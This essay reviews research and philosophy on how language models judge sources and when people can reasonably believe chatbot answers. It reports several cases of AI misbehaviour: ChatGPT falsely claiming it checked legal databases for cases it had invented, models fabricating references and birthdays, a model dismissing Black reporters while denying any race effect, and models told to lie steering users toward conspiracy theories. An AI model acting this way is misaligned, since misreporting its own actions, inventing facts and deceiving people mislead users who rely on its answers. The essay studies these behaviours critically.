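A source can also be so poor that a listener should ignore it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)." They had each model answer every question hundreds of times with and without the hint to measure how much the hint changed the probability of the suggested answer.

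Each hint's effect was measured as the change in the answer's log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for an answer with probability p. The dog's hint raised the log-odds by an average of at least 2 in two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. A rise of 2 takes an answer's probability from 25 percent to about 71 percent. A friend's hint had about the same effect as the dog's, and a professor's had a larger one.

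A dog's opinion has no definite accuracy, so the researchers also described a predictor that was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by:

log(3r/(1 − r))

At r = 25 percent, the predictor does no better than chance, so the formula gives log 1, or zero. Below 25 percent the result is negative, because a suggestion from a predictor that does worse than chance is a reason to choose something else. Qwen and Gemma moved towards the suggested answer in both cases, even when the prompt stated that the predictor was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have added 5.9 to the shift, but it added only 1.5 in Qwen and 0.4 in Gemma.

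When a professor said that the answer was *not* C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models did not work out that a suggestion from a predictor with zero accuracy also rules an answer out. They even moved slightly towards the suggestions of "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The log-odds of the suggested answer rose by an average of 0.44, which would take its probability from 25 to about 34 percent.

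Part of the effect may come from training that rewards agreement with users, since a user who mentions the dog's choice might seem to favour it. But the effect remained substantial when the hint appeared in what looked like a retrieved web page, even with a warning not to trust it, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. These models have 2 to 4 billion parameters, and much larger ones may respond quite differently.

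### "You learned" and "someone said"

Much everyday testimony has no named source. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models give less weight to a fact when it is presented as hearsay. Each item described a scene and asked how likely a further statement was to be true. The model then received one more piece of information, introduced either by "Here is something else you learned" or by "Someone said that". For example, wet ground suggests rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

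Jhang ran this in 15 set-ups, a few of which used the same model in different ways. With "you learned", the models' probabilities moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. When the information was presented as hearsay, the shift was clearly smaller in 13 of the 15 set-ups, by 2 to 9 points. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the average shift fell from 25.3 points to 19.9, so the anonymous report still moved the model almost four fifths as far as "you learned" did.

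That may be a sensible discount, since people describing everyday scenes usually tell the truth. The materials record only the direction in which each fact should move the probability, so Jhang makes no claim about the right amount. But GPT-6.1 Sol also moved in the wrong direction more often with "someone said" (12 percent of items) than with "you learned" (9 percent). An unreliable report might deserve less weight, but it should rarely make a model less confident of something the report supports.

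Some languages mark this distinction in their grammar. In Turkish, the past-tense ending *-DI* typically presents an event as something the speaker witnessed or vouches for, and *-mIş* as something the speaker heard about or inferred (the capitals mark sounds that change with the word). "Ali geldi" means "Ali came", and "Ali gelmiş" means "Ali apparently came". A Turkish speaker who repeats what someone told her therefore often has to signal whether she vouches for it.

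*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) gave people and models sentences that named their source with a phrase meaning "according to", and varied only how trustworthy that source was. People's choice of past-tense ending shifted with trustworthiness, even though the information was always second-hand. In most models the shift was weak, absent or unstable. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human pattern, after the researchers changed the prompt to ask explicitly for a past-tense form. A model that doesn't adjust the ending reports a rumour in the same grammatical form as well-supported information.

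### When the record is in view

Models judge a source much better when the prompt contains its track record. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast each week whether the river would be high or low. A 20-week log listed each forecast beside the outcome. One man was right 18 times and the other 10, no better than chance.

All six models used the log. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated a new river forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more likely when the better forecaster made it. When asked whom to consult, they chose him at least 96 percent of the time.

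Laplace's rule of succession gives an idea of how large the difference should be. It estimates the chance that someone who has been right k times out of n will be right next time as (k + 1)/(n + 2). That is 19/22, or 86 percent, for the better forecaster and 11/22, or 50 percent, for the other. If high and low water are equally likely, the gap should be about 36 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 37.8 points, while Llama 3.3 70B's gap was less than half as large as it should have been.

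Four-year-olds can also compare how often two speakers have been wrong, though from memory and over only four objects. The models' judgments also depended on how a speaker could know what he claimed, as children's do in some experiments. The better forecaster said either that he read a marked post in the water or that a river spirit told him what would happen. His record was the same in both cases, but its effect on the models' belief in his other claims about natural causes was 5 to 18 points smaller when he credited the spirit.

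Those other claims were about things the log did not cover, such as whether a recurring fever came from conditions in the goat pens. Five of the six models still gave the better forecaster an advantage of 18 to 30 points. When he blamed spirits of the burial ground instead, the advantage was at most 6 points. The models already rated the spirits as very unlikely, which left little room for a poor record to lower the rating. But when Guan had them answer as residents of a village that believed in spirits, the difference between the goat-pen and spirit claims remained in four of those five models.

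In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models can also build up trust over time. A model had to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant drew a chip from the same urn and reported its colour truthfully 80 percent of the time. The model did not know this rate and had to estimate it.

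In one version, the model learned after each of 12 rounds whether the report had been true, and the researchers scored its estimates. The smaller OpenAI model's estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76. The remaining gap below 0.8 is expected, because before the last round the model has seen only 11 reports, of which about 8.8 are true on average, and Laplace's rule gives 9.8/13, or 0.75. The other models tested over 12 rounds also approached 0.8, including Claude Opus 5, which at first trusted the reporter too much.

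### Why a real outlet is harder to judge

The log in Guan's experiment gives the model all the information it needs, since it lists the successes and failures of named forecasters on the same kind of question as the new forecast. A model asked about a real news site has no such log, so it probably relies on what people have written about the site's reputation. People write more about famous sites, which may be one reason popularity had more influence than reliability in Learn2Discern.

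Guan also let the models reason briefly before answering, while the basic version of Learn2Discern allowed only a number. This probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because step-by-step reasoning in Learn2Discern improved the models' response to true claims more clearly than their response to reliable sites. A better test would be to give models the same questions with a log of each site's past errors. If they then favoured the reliable sites, the problem would mostly be that they had lacked those records.

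Many of these results come from older models. The newest model in Learn2Discern was GPT-5, and *The SMeL Test* used models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Learn2Discern's main finding may still hold, since newer and larger models had better truth discernment but no better source discernment. Models have probably improved most at choosing between conflicting documents, because reasoning already helped with this a great deal in 2025.

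Newer models can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a source they know nothing about. When Arnold and colleagues gave the models no feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5 set the reporter's reliability at exactly one half in 73 percent of sessions, a value at which the report carries no information. GPT-5.6 Terra, the larger OpenAI model, treated the reporter as either completely reliable or worthless in almost every session, while Opus 5 never dismissed a report.

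Irrelevant details about the reporter also affected the model's judgments. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna dismissed 46 percent of reports from people described in the prompt as Black and 9 percent from people described as white, often adding that it was not taking race into account. When it did estimate reliability, it trusted the Black reporters slightly more. At low effort, adding a warning that the reports were not always accurate barely changed the model's trust in the reporters it assessed, but raised the share of reports it dismissed from 34 to 72 percent for Black reporters and from 13 to 37 percent for white ones.

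## When is it reasonable to believe what a language model says?

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer also has to judge a source, often with less information than a model that receives two documents with their web addresses. She sees only one answer, stated confidently. It seems reasonable for her to believe the reply if she asked for the capital of Hungary, but not if she asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the two replies may sound equally certain. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what makes it reasonable to believe another person, and their theories offer different ways of treating these two answers.

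### Trust that rests on evidence

David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748), reprinted in *Biography of David Hume*, argues that people trust testimony only because they have found from experience that reports usually match the facts, much as they expect better weather in June than in December. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to other kinds, such as observation and inference.

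Hume listed the human qualities that make testimony worth believing: a fairly good memory, an inclination to tell the truth, and shame at being caught in a falsehood. A language model remembers some facts well and others poorly, and Scott Alexander complained that it has no shame. But Hume's theory requires only an observed link between a kind of report and the facts, and the strength of the belief should match the strength of that link. A follower of Hume could therefore trust a chatbot about capitals and distrust it about birthdays, if she had evidence of how accurate it is on each.

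In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady objected to Hume's argument for trusting testimony because nobody has personally checked more than a tiny share of what they have been told. Hume could also count other people's observations, but we learn about those through testimony, so the argument would assume what it is meant to justify.

Elizabeth Fricker defended a more modest reductionism in "Against Gullibility" (1994). In her view, hearers need grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular occasion, but they don't have to show that testimony in general is reliable. They should therefore monitor the speaker for signs that she is insincere or doesn't know what she is talking about. Much of this monitoring is automatic, and hearers may be unable to say what made them suspicious. Hume had already named some of the signs, such as witnesses contradicting each other, standing to gain from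 what they claim, or speaking with hesitation or too much vehemence.

A chatbot's answer shows few of these signs. A model that invents a birthday gains nothing from the date it picks, and it doesn't hesitate unless it has learned to express doubt. Someone who monitors it as she would a person will find nothing wrong, whether the answer is true or false. To meet Fricker's demand, she would have to look for other signs, such as whether much has been written about the person or whether the date changes when she asks again.

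A well-known objection to reductionism is that it requires too much of young children. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists this objection among the arguments against placing such demands on hearers. A three-year-old can know that germs exist because her mother told her, but she can't assess the evidence for her mother's reliability.

Fricker replied that children can't avoid simple trust while they are still learning how the world works, and that the demand to monitor speakers applies to mature hearers. Automatic monitoring is also less demanding than reasoning about evidence. The four-year-olds who compared how often two women misnamed things were already doing something like this monitoring. It is harder to say the same of the three-year-olds who kept believing false statements about a sticker.

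Jennifer Lackey argued in 2005 that the objection about young children also counts against philosophers who let children trust by default. These philosophers still hold that a hearer should stop trusting when she has a reason to doubt, but a child too young to weigh reasons for trusting someone is presumably also too young to weigh reasons for doubting them. This seems right, so children are a problem for both sides. An adult who has read about chatbots' mistakes can weigh both kinds of reason.

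### Trust by default

Thomas Reid, a critic of Hume, thought that trust comes first and that experience only limits it. In the passages collected in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argues that perception involves no reasoning, so a person who sees a tree simply believes it is there. His *Inquiry* (1764) treats testimony similarly, arguing that people are born with tendencies to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He reasoned that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in children, but it is strongest in them.

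Reid's account depends on both tendencies. A chatbot's user has the tendency to believe, but the model has no inborn tendency to tell the truth. Any accuracy it has comes from the texts and the later training that its developers chose.

Coady bases his defence of default trust on language instead of instinct. If people's reports bore no relation to the facts, a newcomer could never learn what their words meant, so wherever a language works, many reports must be true. Language models learned from such reports, which helps explain why they are right about the capital of Hungary. But this argument supports only a general link between reports and facts, since English would work just as well if nobody had ever made a true statement about Kalai's birthday.

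Tyler Burge argued in "Content Preservation" (1993) that a person may accept something she understands and that is presented to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. His reasoning was that an intelligible message suggests a rational source, and rational sources tend to present truths. The first step is weak for language models, because a model's sentences remain intelligible even when it is guessing.

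If these default views apply to machines at all, they permit a user to believe a chatbot until she has good reason to doubt it. The question is then whether having heard of hallucination is reason enough. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes seems too weak, because people also lie and misremember, yet it is reasonable to believe a stranger's directions to the station. Knowing that a model is usually wrong about a certain kind of question is a much better reason for doubt, and it applies to the birthdays of little-known people but not to capital cities.

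Hume's and Burge's theories therefore have much the same implications for an informed adult. They differ about a user who knows nothing about chatbots. It might be reasonable for her to believe the invented birthday under Burge's principle, but not under Hume's theory.

### Giving one's word

Richard Moran thinks both sides overlook what a speaker does when she tells someone something. His *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. On his account, the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, which gives the hearer a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) likewise argues that a hearer can be entitled to believe a claim because she understands that someone is telling it to her, rather than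 because she has evidence for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes an example of Kant's that shows the difference between giving people evidence and giving them your word. A man who packs a suitcase in front of others, with no intention of leaving, gives them misleading evidence that he is about to travel, but he hasn't asked them to take his word for anything. If he says "I am leaving town", he invites them to believe him and takes responsibility for the claim.

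In Graham (2020), a review of Moran's later book, Sang-Hee says that a store closes early tonight, and the reviewer changes his plans because he believes her. A chatbot could produce the same sentence, but it can't answer for a mistake or make amends. On Moran's assurance view, the user therefore hasn't been given anyone's word, and the chatbot's answer is at best evidence. That evidence may still be very good, as a thermometer's reading is, so the view is compatible with believing the answer.

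Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, argues that a speaker's assurance is weak support by itself, because even when she is sincere, the hearer has no guaranteed access to her commitment to what she says. *Understanding that We're Getting Told* proposes amending Moran's view to recognise that listeners use evidence to interpret what a speaker is doing. A speaker can also sincerely give full assurance of something false, as when she vouches for a date she has misremembered.

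Assurance probably helps most by changing how speakers behave, because people who will have to answer for a mistake have a reason to check first. A company could offer customers a similar assurance, though from itself and not from the model, by promising to compensate them for its chatbot's errors.

### Is a model's answer testimony?

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that most philosophers would deny that a language model can give testimony. They hold that someone who testifies must intend to do so, must be open to criticism as a rational and responsible person, and must be capable of being trusted and of betraying that trust. Fricker called recorded railway announcements "fake testimony" for this kind of reason, though she accepted that passengers may reasonably believe them.

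Freiman and Boaz Miller earlier proposed the term "quasi-testimony" for statements by machines. Freiman now develops the idea as "AI-testimony", which has three conditions. The output must state or imply a claim, an AI system must have generated it without a person's direct involvement, and the hearer must experience it much as she would a person's testimony. This includes an automated assistant that looks up vaccination figures and composes a sentence about them, but not a defibrillator that plays recorded instructions.

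These conditions describe a kind of statement but don't settle when to believe it. Freiman's definition of knowledge from AI-testimony adds only that the claim must be true. Taken literally, it would count a user as knowing Kalai's birthday when a model had merely guessed it correctly, so it needs a condition that rules out luck. Nikolaj Pedersen argued at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026) that many true beliefs from AI are not knowledge because they are not safe, meaning roughly that they could too easily have been false. A guessed birthday is an extreme case, since 364 of the 365 possible dates would have been wrong.

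Another approach compares a model to an instrument. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that an instrument doesn't have to be right to be useful, as long as its errors are stable. If a clock is always ten minutes fast, its owner can subtract ten minutes and know the time, but she can't correct for a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

Iizuka gives ChatGPT's Japanese translations of philosophical terms as an example of stable error. ChatGPT mistranslated "reliabilism" in a few recurring ways, which an experienced user could recognise and correct. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai. These errors were more like the erratic clock, because no rule would turn them into the right date.

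Iizuka also considers users who take an answer at face value but reject answers that seem wrong. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are true, and *b* the chance that the user correctly judges whether an answer is true. The share of her resulting beliefs that are true is:

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If 60 percent of a model's answers are true and a reader judges 90 percent of them correctly, about 93 percent of the answers she believes will be true. A mediocre source can therefore be useful to a reader with good judgment, but few readers can judge names and dates that accurately. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that in March 2023 ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1802. A reader who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 would reject this date, but one who doesn't might accept it. If the answer is a stranger's birthday,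 a reader can do little better than guess whether it is true, so only about 60 percent of such answers she believes will be true.

John Greco suggested at the same conference that no single model of how people might gain knowledge from generative AI will fit every system. He has proposed four, in which the AI is an external instrument, an artificial agent, an extension of the user, or part of a group agent. A chatbot that runs a calculation seems closer to an instrument, while one that discusses a diagnosis with a team of doctors might be closer to a member of a group.

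Edward Mark's account is more precise about sources. He argued that a language model can report what an expert would say, and that a user is then justified in believing a claim if the expert is an authority on the subject, there is a statement in which the expert asserts the claim, the model reports its content reliably, and the user has good reason to think so. This account handles both opening examples. Many authorities have written that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, but if nobody ever wrote down Kalai's birthday, the second condition fails because there is no statement for the model to report.

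Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories like Freiman's help much. He proposes that philosophers treat a model as if it were a human testifier and work out what they would conclude about the person. They can apply that conclusion to the model if the features that support it have close counterparts in the model and no known difference undermines it. This doesn't require anyone to think that models have intentions.

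Bell gives the example of patients, who reasonably defer to doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. A model's opacity therefore isn't enough by itself to make deference unreasonable. Bell also gives the example of a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree. The layperson can consider the experts' track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them.

Bell thinks these clues carry over to AI systems. Track records do so easily, but agreement is less useful when two chatbots have learned from much the same text, because they may share a mistake. Bell also compares an expert's assertion to an output marked as highly confident, but models' stated confidence can be far too high, as GPT-5.6 Sol's was on open mathematical problems. The comparison is still a good starting point because it shows which human clues need separate testing before anyone relies on them.

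*The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, a thesis, concludes that a model can sometimes be a credible expert but not a credible ordinary testifier. For a user deciding what to believe, these labels matter less than whether the answer is likely to be true and whether she has good reason to think so.

### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Many philosophers doubt that language models believe anything, but Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) argues that people can learn a claim from a speaker who doesn't believe it. In her example, Stella, a primary school teacher, rejects evolution on religious grounds. She recognises that the scientific evidence supports it, though, and thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey concludes that the pupils know this, although Stella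 doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

The pupils' knowledge may really come from the biologists whose work Stella passes on, but Lackey has another case in which no such expert exists. As rodney retells it in the personal blog *sotto voce*, Bertha mistakes every deer for a horse but always reports it as a deer. Her neighbour Henry has good evidence that her reports are accurate, and Lackey argues that he can learn from her that there was a deer on the trail. The case is bizarre, but it illustrates that Henry needs Bertha's statements to be accurate, whatever she believes.

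If Lackey is right, users can learn from models without first settling whether models have beliefs, a question on which philosophers disagree. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts, while Freiman and Bell assume that chatbots lack intentions. Even if a model has a belief, that belief can be false, as the implanted one about baking temperatures was.

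Stella is a good source because the evidence determines what she teaches. Suppose a pupil asks her for an obscure biologist's birthday, and she makes one up in her usual classroom voice. The pupils would probably believe her answer as readily as the lesson on evolution, but they wouldn't know the birthday, even if she happened to be right. Her reliability about the curriculum doesn't extend to questions on which she has no evidence.

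*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) similarly describes language models as reliably passing on information that other people have already justified, without having reasons of their own. This is a fair account of their answers about capital cities, but it doesn't cover answers containing information that nobody supplied.

### Do the usual checks work?

Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that five checks people commonly use on claims they find online all work badly for chatbots. People ask whether the source has authority, whether it writes like someone who knows the subject, whether the claim is plausible, whether the source is right about things they already know, and whether other sources agree.

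Magnus's argument about authority is his least convincing. He says that a chatbot models only what people say, not the world, and so cannot care whether its statements are true. He considers a program that was trained on records of the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that in a chatbot, any such representation would be mixed up with everything else people have written, including discussions of Shakespeare's Othello.

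Readers trust an encyclopedia, which has no concern for truth itself, because its editors check the entries. Developers also check some of what models produce, especially in mathematics and programming, and reward the answers that pass. A model could therefore have authority in subjects where this checking is thorough, even if it had none on birthdays.

Magnus is more persuasive about style. A person who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so her style is some evidence of knowledge. Training a language model on fluent text breaks this link, so its invented references can look as tidy as real ones.

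He argues that judging plausibility can help us reject a chatbot's answer, but not accept one. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers. One reply said that it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the name alone shows to be wrong. A plausible answer may still be a guess, and the chatbot may give no sign that it is guessing. This is less true of models that often admit ignorance, such as gpt-5-thinking-mini, but even they are far from admitting it every time.

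The next check is to test a source on questions the hearer can already answer. Magnus calls this "calibration", though the word here does not mean matching a source's confidence to its accuracy. The check usually works for people because it would be a coincidence if a speaker's knowledge ended exactly where the hearer's did. ChatGPT, however, described a widely discussed argument about inductive risk quite well and then gave terrible answers about the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis.

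People can test a language model only on what they already know, which tends to be what many others have written about. They are therefore likely to test it on its strongest subjects and then rely on it for weaker ones.

Magnus also thinks that asking several chatbots, or asking the same one again, does little good. In 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. It replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not search. A judge later fined two lawyers for citing cases that did not exist.

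Asking a language model the original question again, instead of asking it for reassurance, can help a user spot errors. Farquhar and colleagues found that disagreement between the answers is a fairly good sign of error.

### What a track record can show

Magnus doesn't claim to have proved that nobody can trust a chatbot, and he allows that there may be other checks. An obvious one is a published track record, but he doubts that a single figure would be much use, because reliability differs between chatbots, changes when developers update them, and depends on the topic and the wording of the question. Updates can change reliability a great deal, as the drop in hallucination rate from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra showed.

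These are good reasons to want a more detailed record. A doctor's success with patients is weak evidence about her tax advice, but her patients can still rely on it for medical advice because they can tell the two subjects apart. Testers could record how well each version of a model answers each kind of question. In one respect this is easier than with people. As Iizuka notes, users can repeatedly ask the same chatbot slightly different versions of a question, which would be rude to do to a person, and millions of users can share the quirks they find.

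An example with invented numbers shows why the details matter. Suppose a user asks a model 100 questions. Seventy are about well-documented facts, of which the model gets 95 percent right. The other 30 are about obscure facts, of which it gets 30 percent right. It answers all of them in the same tone. The expected number of right answers is:

70 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.30 = 66.5 + 9 = 75.5

A user who can't tell the two kinds of question apart therefore has a source that is 75.5 percent reliable on average. That figure is too low for well-documented facts and much too high for obscure ones. Testing the model first may mislead her further. If she tries ten well-documented questions, there is a 60 percent chance that it will get all ten right, and she may conclude that it hardly ever makes mistakes.

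Now suppose that the model abstains on 24 of the obscure questions and gets half of the other six right.

| | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 75.5 | 24.5 | 75.5% |
| Abstains on 24 obscure questions | 76 | 69.5 | 6.5 | 91.4% |

The model's answers have become much more trustworthy, although it has learned no new facts. The user loses six right answers and avoids 18 wrong ones. Most of the gain comes from identifying which questions are obscure. If the model declined 24 of the obscure questions at random, 89.9 percent of its remaining answers would still be right. Declining 24 of all 100 questions at random would leave that share at 75.5 percent.

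The user could try to get the same result by rejecting doubtful answers herself. According to Iizuka's formula, she would need to judge about 78 percent of the answers correctly to make her beliefs as reliable as the more cautious model's answers. She would also throw away about 17 right answers, instead of the six lost when the model abstains. It is therefore better for her if the model abstains, provided it can identify the questions it can't answer reliably well enough.

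The example also shows how the theories of testimony can permit belief in one of a model's answers and not another. Someone who knows that her question is about a well-documented subject has good evidence for the answer, as Hume requires, and no special reason to doubt it, as Burge requires. If she knows that the subject is obscure, she lacks that evidence and has a special reason for doubt. If she can't tell, the average is the best figure she has, and it matters what she plans to do with the answer.

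### Questions, stakes and defeaters

The calculation that showed when a model should risk an answer in a test also shows when a user should act on one. If acting on a right answer gains her one unit, acting on a wrong one costs her *k* units and *p* is the probability that the answer is right, acting pays on average only if:

k < p / (1 − p)

In the example, answers from the model that answers everything are worth acting on if a mistake does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. For the model that can abstain, the limit rises to almost 11 times. The limit is 19 times if the user knows that a question is well documented, but only 0.43 times for an obscure question that the first model has answered.

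A 30 percent chance of being right may be good enough in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does no harm. Even 95 percent isn't good enough for a medicine dose if a mistake could cause serious harm and a pharmacist could easily check the dose. The user might reasonably think the dose is probably right and still refuse to act on it without checking.

Whether it is reasonable to believe a language model depends as much on the kind of question as on the stakes. Capital cities, standard science and the plots of famous novels are usually well documented. Answers about the birthdays of little-known people, references on narrow topics and recently changed rules are much riskier. A mathematical result or a piece of code may be trustworthy even if it is new, because the user or a computer can test it.

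Defeaters can then lower the probability of a particular answer. Some are reasons to think the claim is false, as when a government website gives a different benefit rate. Others are reasons to think the answer is unreliable, as when the model gives a different birthday on each attempt or cites a paper that doesn't exist. A false statement in the prompt is also a reason of this second kind, because the model may repeat it. A defeater may be overturned. If the government page turns out to be out of date, the user can return to the model's figure. But she can use a defeater only if she remembers which of her beliefs came from the chatbot.

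Popular myths are the hardest case, because they can pass nearly all of these tests. A model that has learned the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains may repeat it on every attempt. A user with no reason to doubt the answer could be entirely reasonable in believing it and still be wrong, as she could if a well-read friend had told her the same thing.

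## Do people check a chatbot as they would check a person?

Four-year-olds who hear a woman call a brush a plate are less willing to believe her about the next object. Adults also listen for hesitation and for signs that a speaker doesn't know the subject. People seem to use many of the same clues with chatbots, but some of these clues are weak evidence about whether a model's answer is right.

### What an explanation conveys

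*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the study, 301 American adults each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure.

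The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, which the participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true, following Kadavath and colleagues. The table compares ranking scores.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence in its answers |
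|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

A typical participant would rate a right answer above a wrong one about 59 percent of the time, while the models' internal confidence would be higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time. The models' explanations left out most of this information, and people generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at spotting errors in it.

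On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Deferring to the model was therefore reasonable for most of them. They had no better source and could not look for one during the experiment.

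In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average ranking score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of about nine words.

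Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They reused the ratings from the second experiment rather than testing a new group, and kept only those where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the correct one.

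Telling a model how sure to sound can also introduce errors into its explanations. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it made up a reason for doubt, suggesting that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

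### Friendly chatbots and warnings

Many people assume that machines lack intuition and judgement, which could make them more careful with a chatbot than with a person. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a conversational style weakens this assumption. People trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026). The experiment involved 477 adults and false health advice from a chatbot called Aida, according to the Russian newspaper Век (*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, 2026). Checking the facts protected people, but only about half did so.

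Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot to help them, and found that they were less susceptible to the chatbot's errors when it was polite. The two results can both be right, because politeness is different from chattiness and a quiz is different from health advice. Still, together they make it hard to say that a more human manner is simply bad for users' judgement.

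People distinguish between a chatbot and an expert. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports two experiments about nanoparticles in sunscreen. In one, 1,059 participants rated a scientist as more trustworthy than a chatbot. In the other, with 508 participants, a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on trust. Warnings about hallucination have worked better, leading readers to rate false passages as less accurate without significantly changing their ratings of true ones.

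People may follow a chatbot when it is their only adviser, even if they trust a scientist more. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, described in PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Those who received wrong advice from an AI gave a third as many right answers as people without it and were more than twice as confident.

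The questions suited the purpose well, because few people remember such details and one colour sounds as likely as another. Questions about birthdays are similar. For the same reason, the experiments are weaker evidence about subjects where people can check an answer against their own knowledge.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People whose model promoted the theory found the model more informative than people whose model argued against it, and came away with more trust in AI.

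Some results were more encouraging. Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory than when it argued for it, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Misleading conversations also had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while debunking conversations greatly improved them. People may be more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, but this protection came from the model's instructions or training rather than from people's own vigilance.

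### When users notice a mistake

Users who catch a chatbot's error often respond much as they would to a person. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), a thesis, examines real conversations in which users noticed errors, drawn from a large public collection. Some users contradicted the chatbot with the correct information. Others tested it with questions whose answers they already knew, a check that Magnus thinks works badly for chatbots. Because the thesis covers only conversations in which users noticed an error, it can't show how many errors users missed.

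Noticing a mistake helps a user later only if it makes her warier of similar answers. A person who catches a chatbot inventing a reference should doubt its next reference, but not necessarily its arithmetic. Most of the experiments above measured trust on a single occasion, so they don't show whether people who use a chatbot for months learn which of its answers to doubt. Even those people could learn only from the errors they noticed.

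### Children and robots

Psychologists have repeated the experiments on selective trust, replacing some of the people with robots. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. Each child watched a robot or a person name familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly. The researchers then tested whether the child would accept new names from the same informant.

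Children were willing to learn from an accurate informant, whether a person or a robot. When the informant had made mistakes, younger children trusted a person more than a robot, while older children distrusted both.

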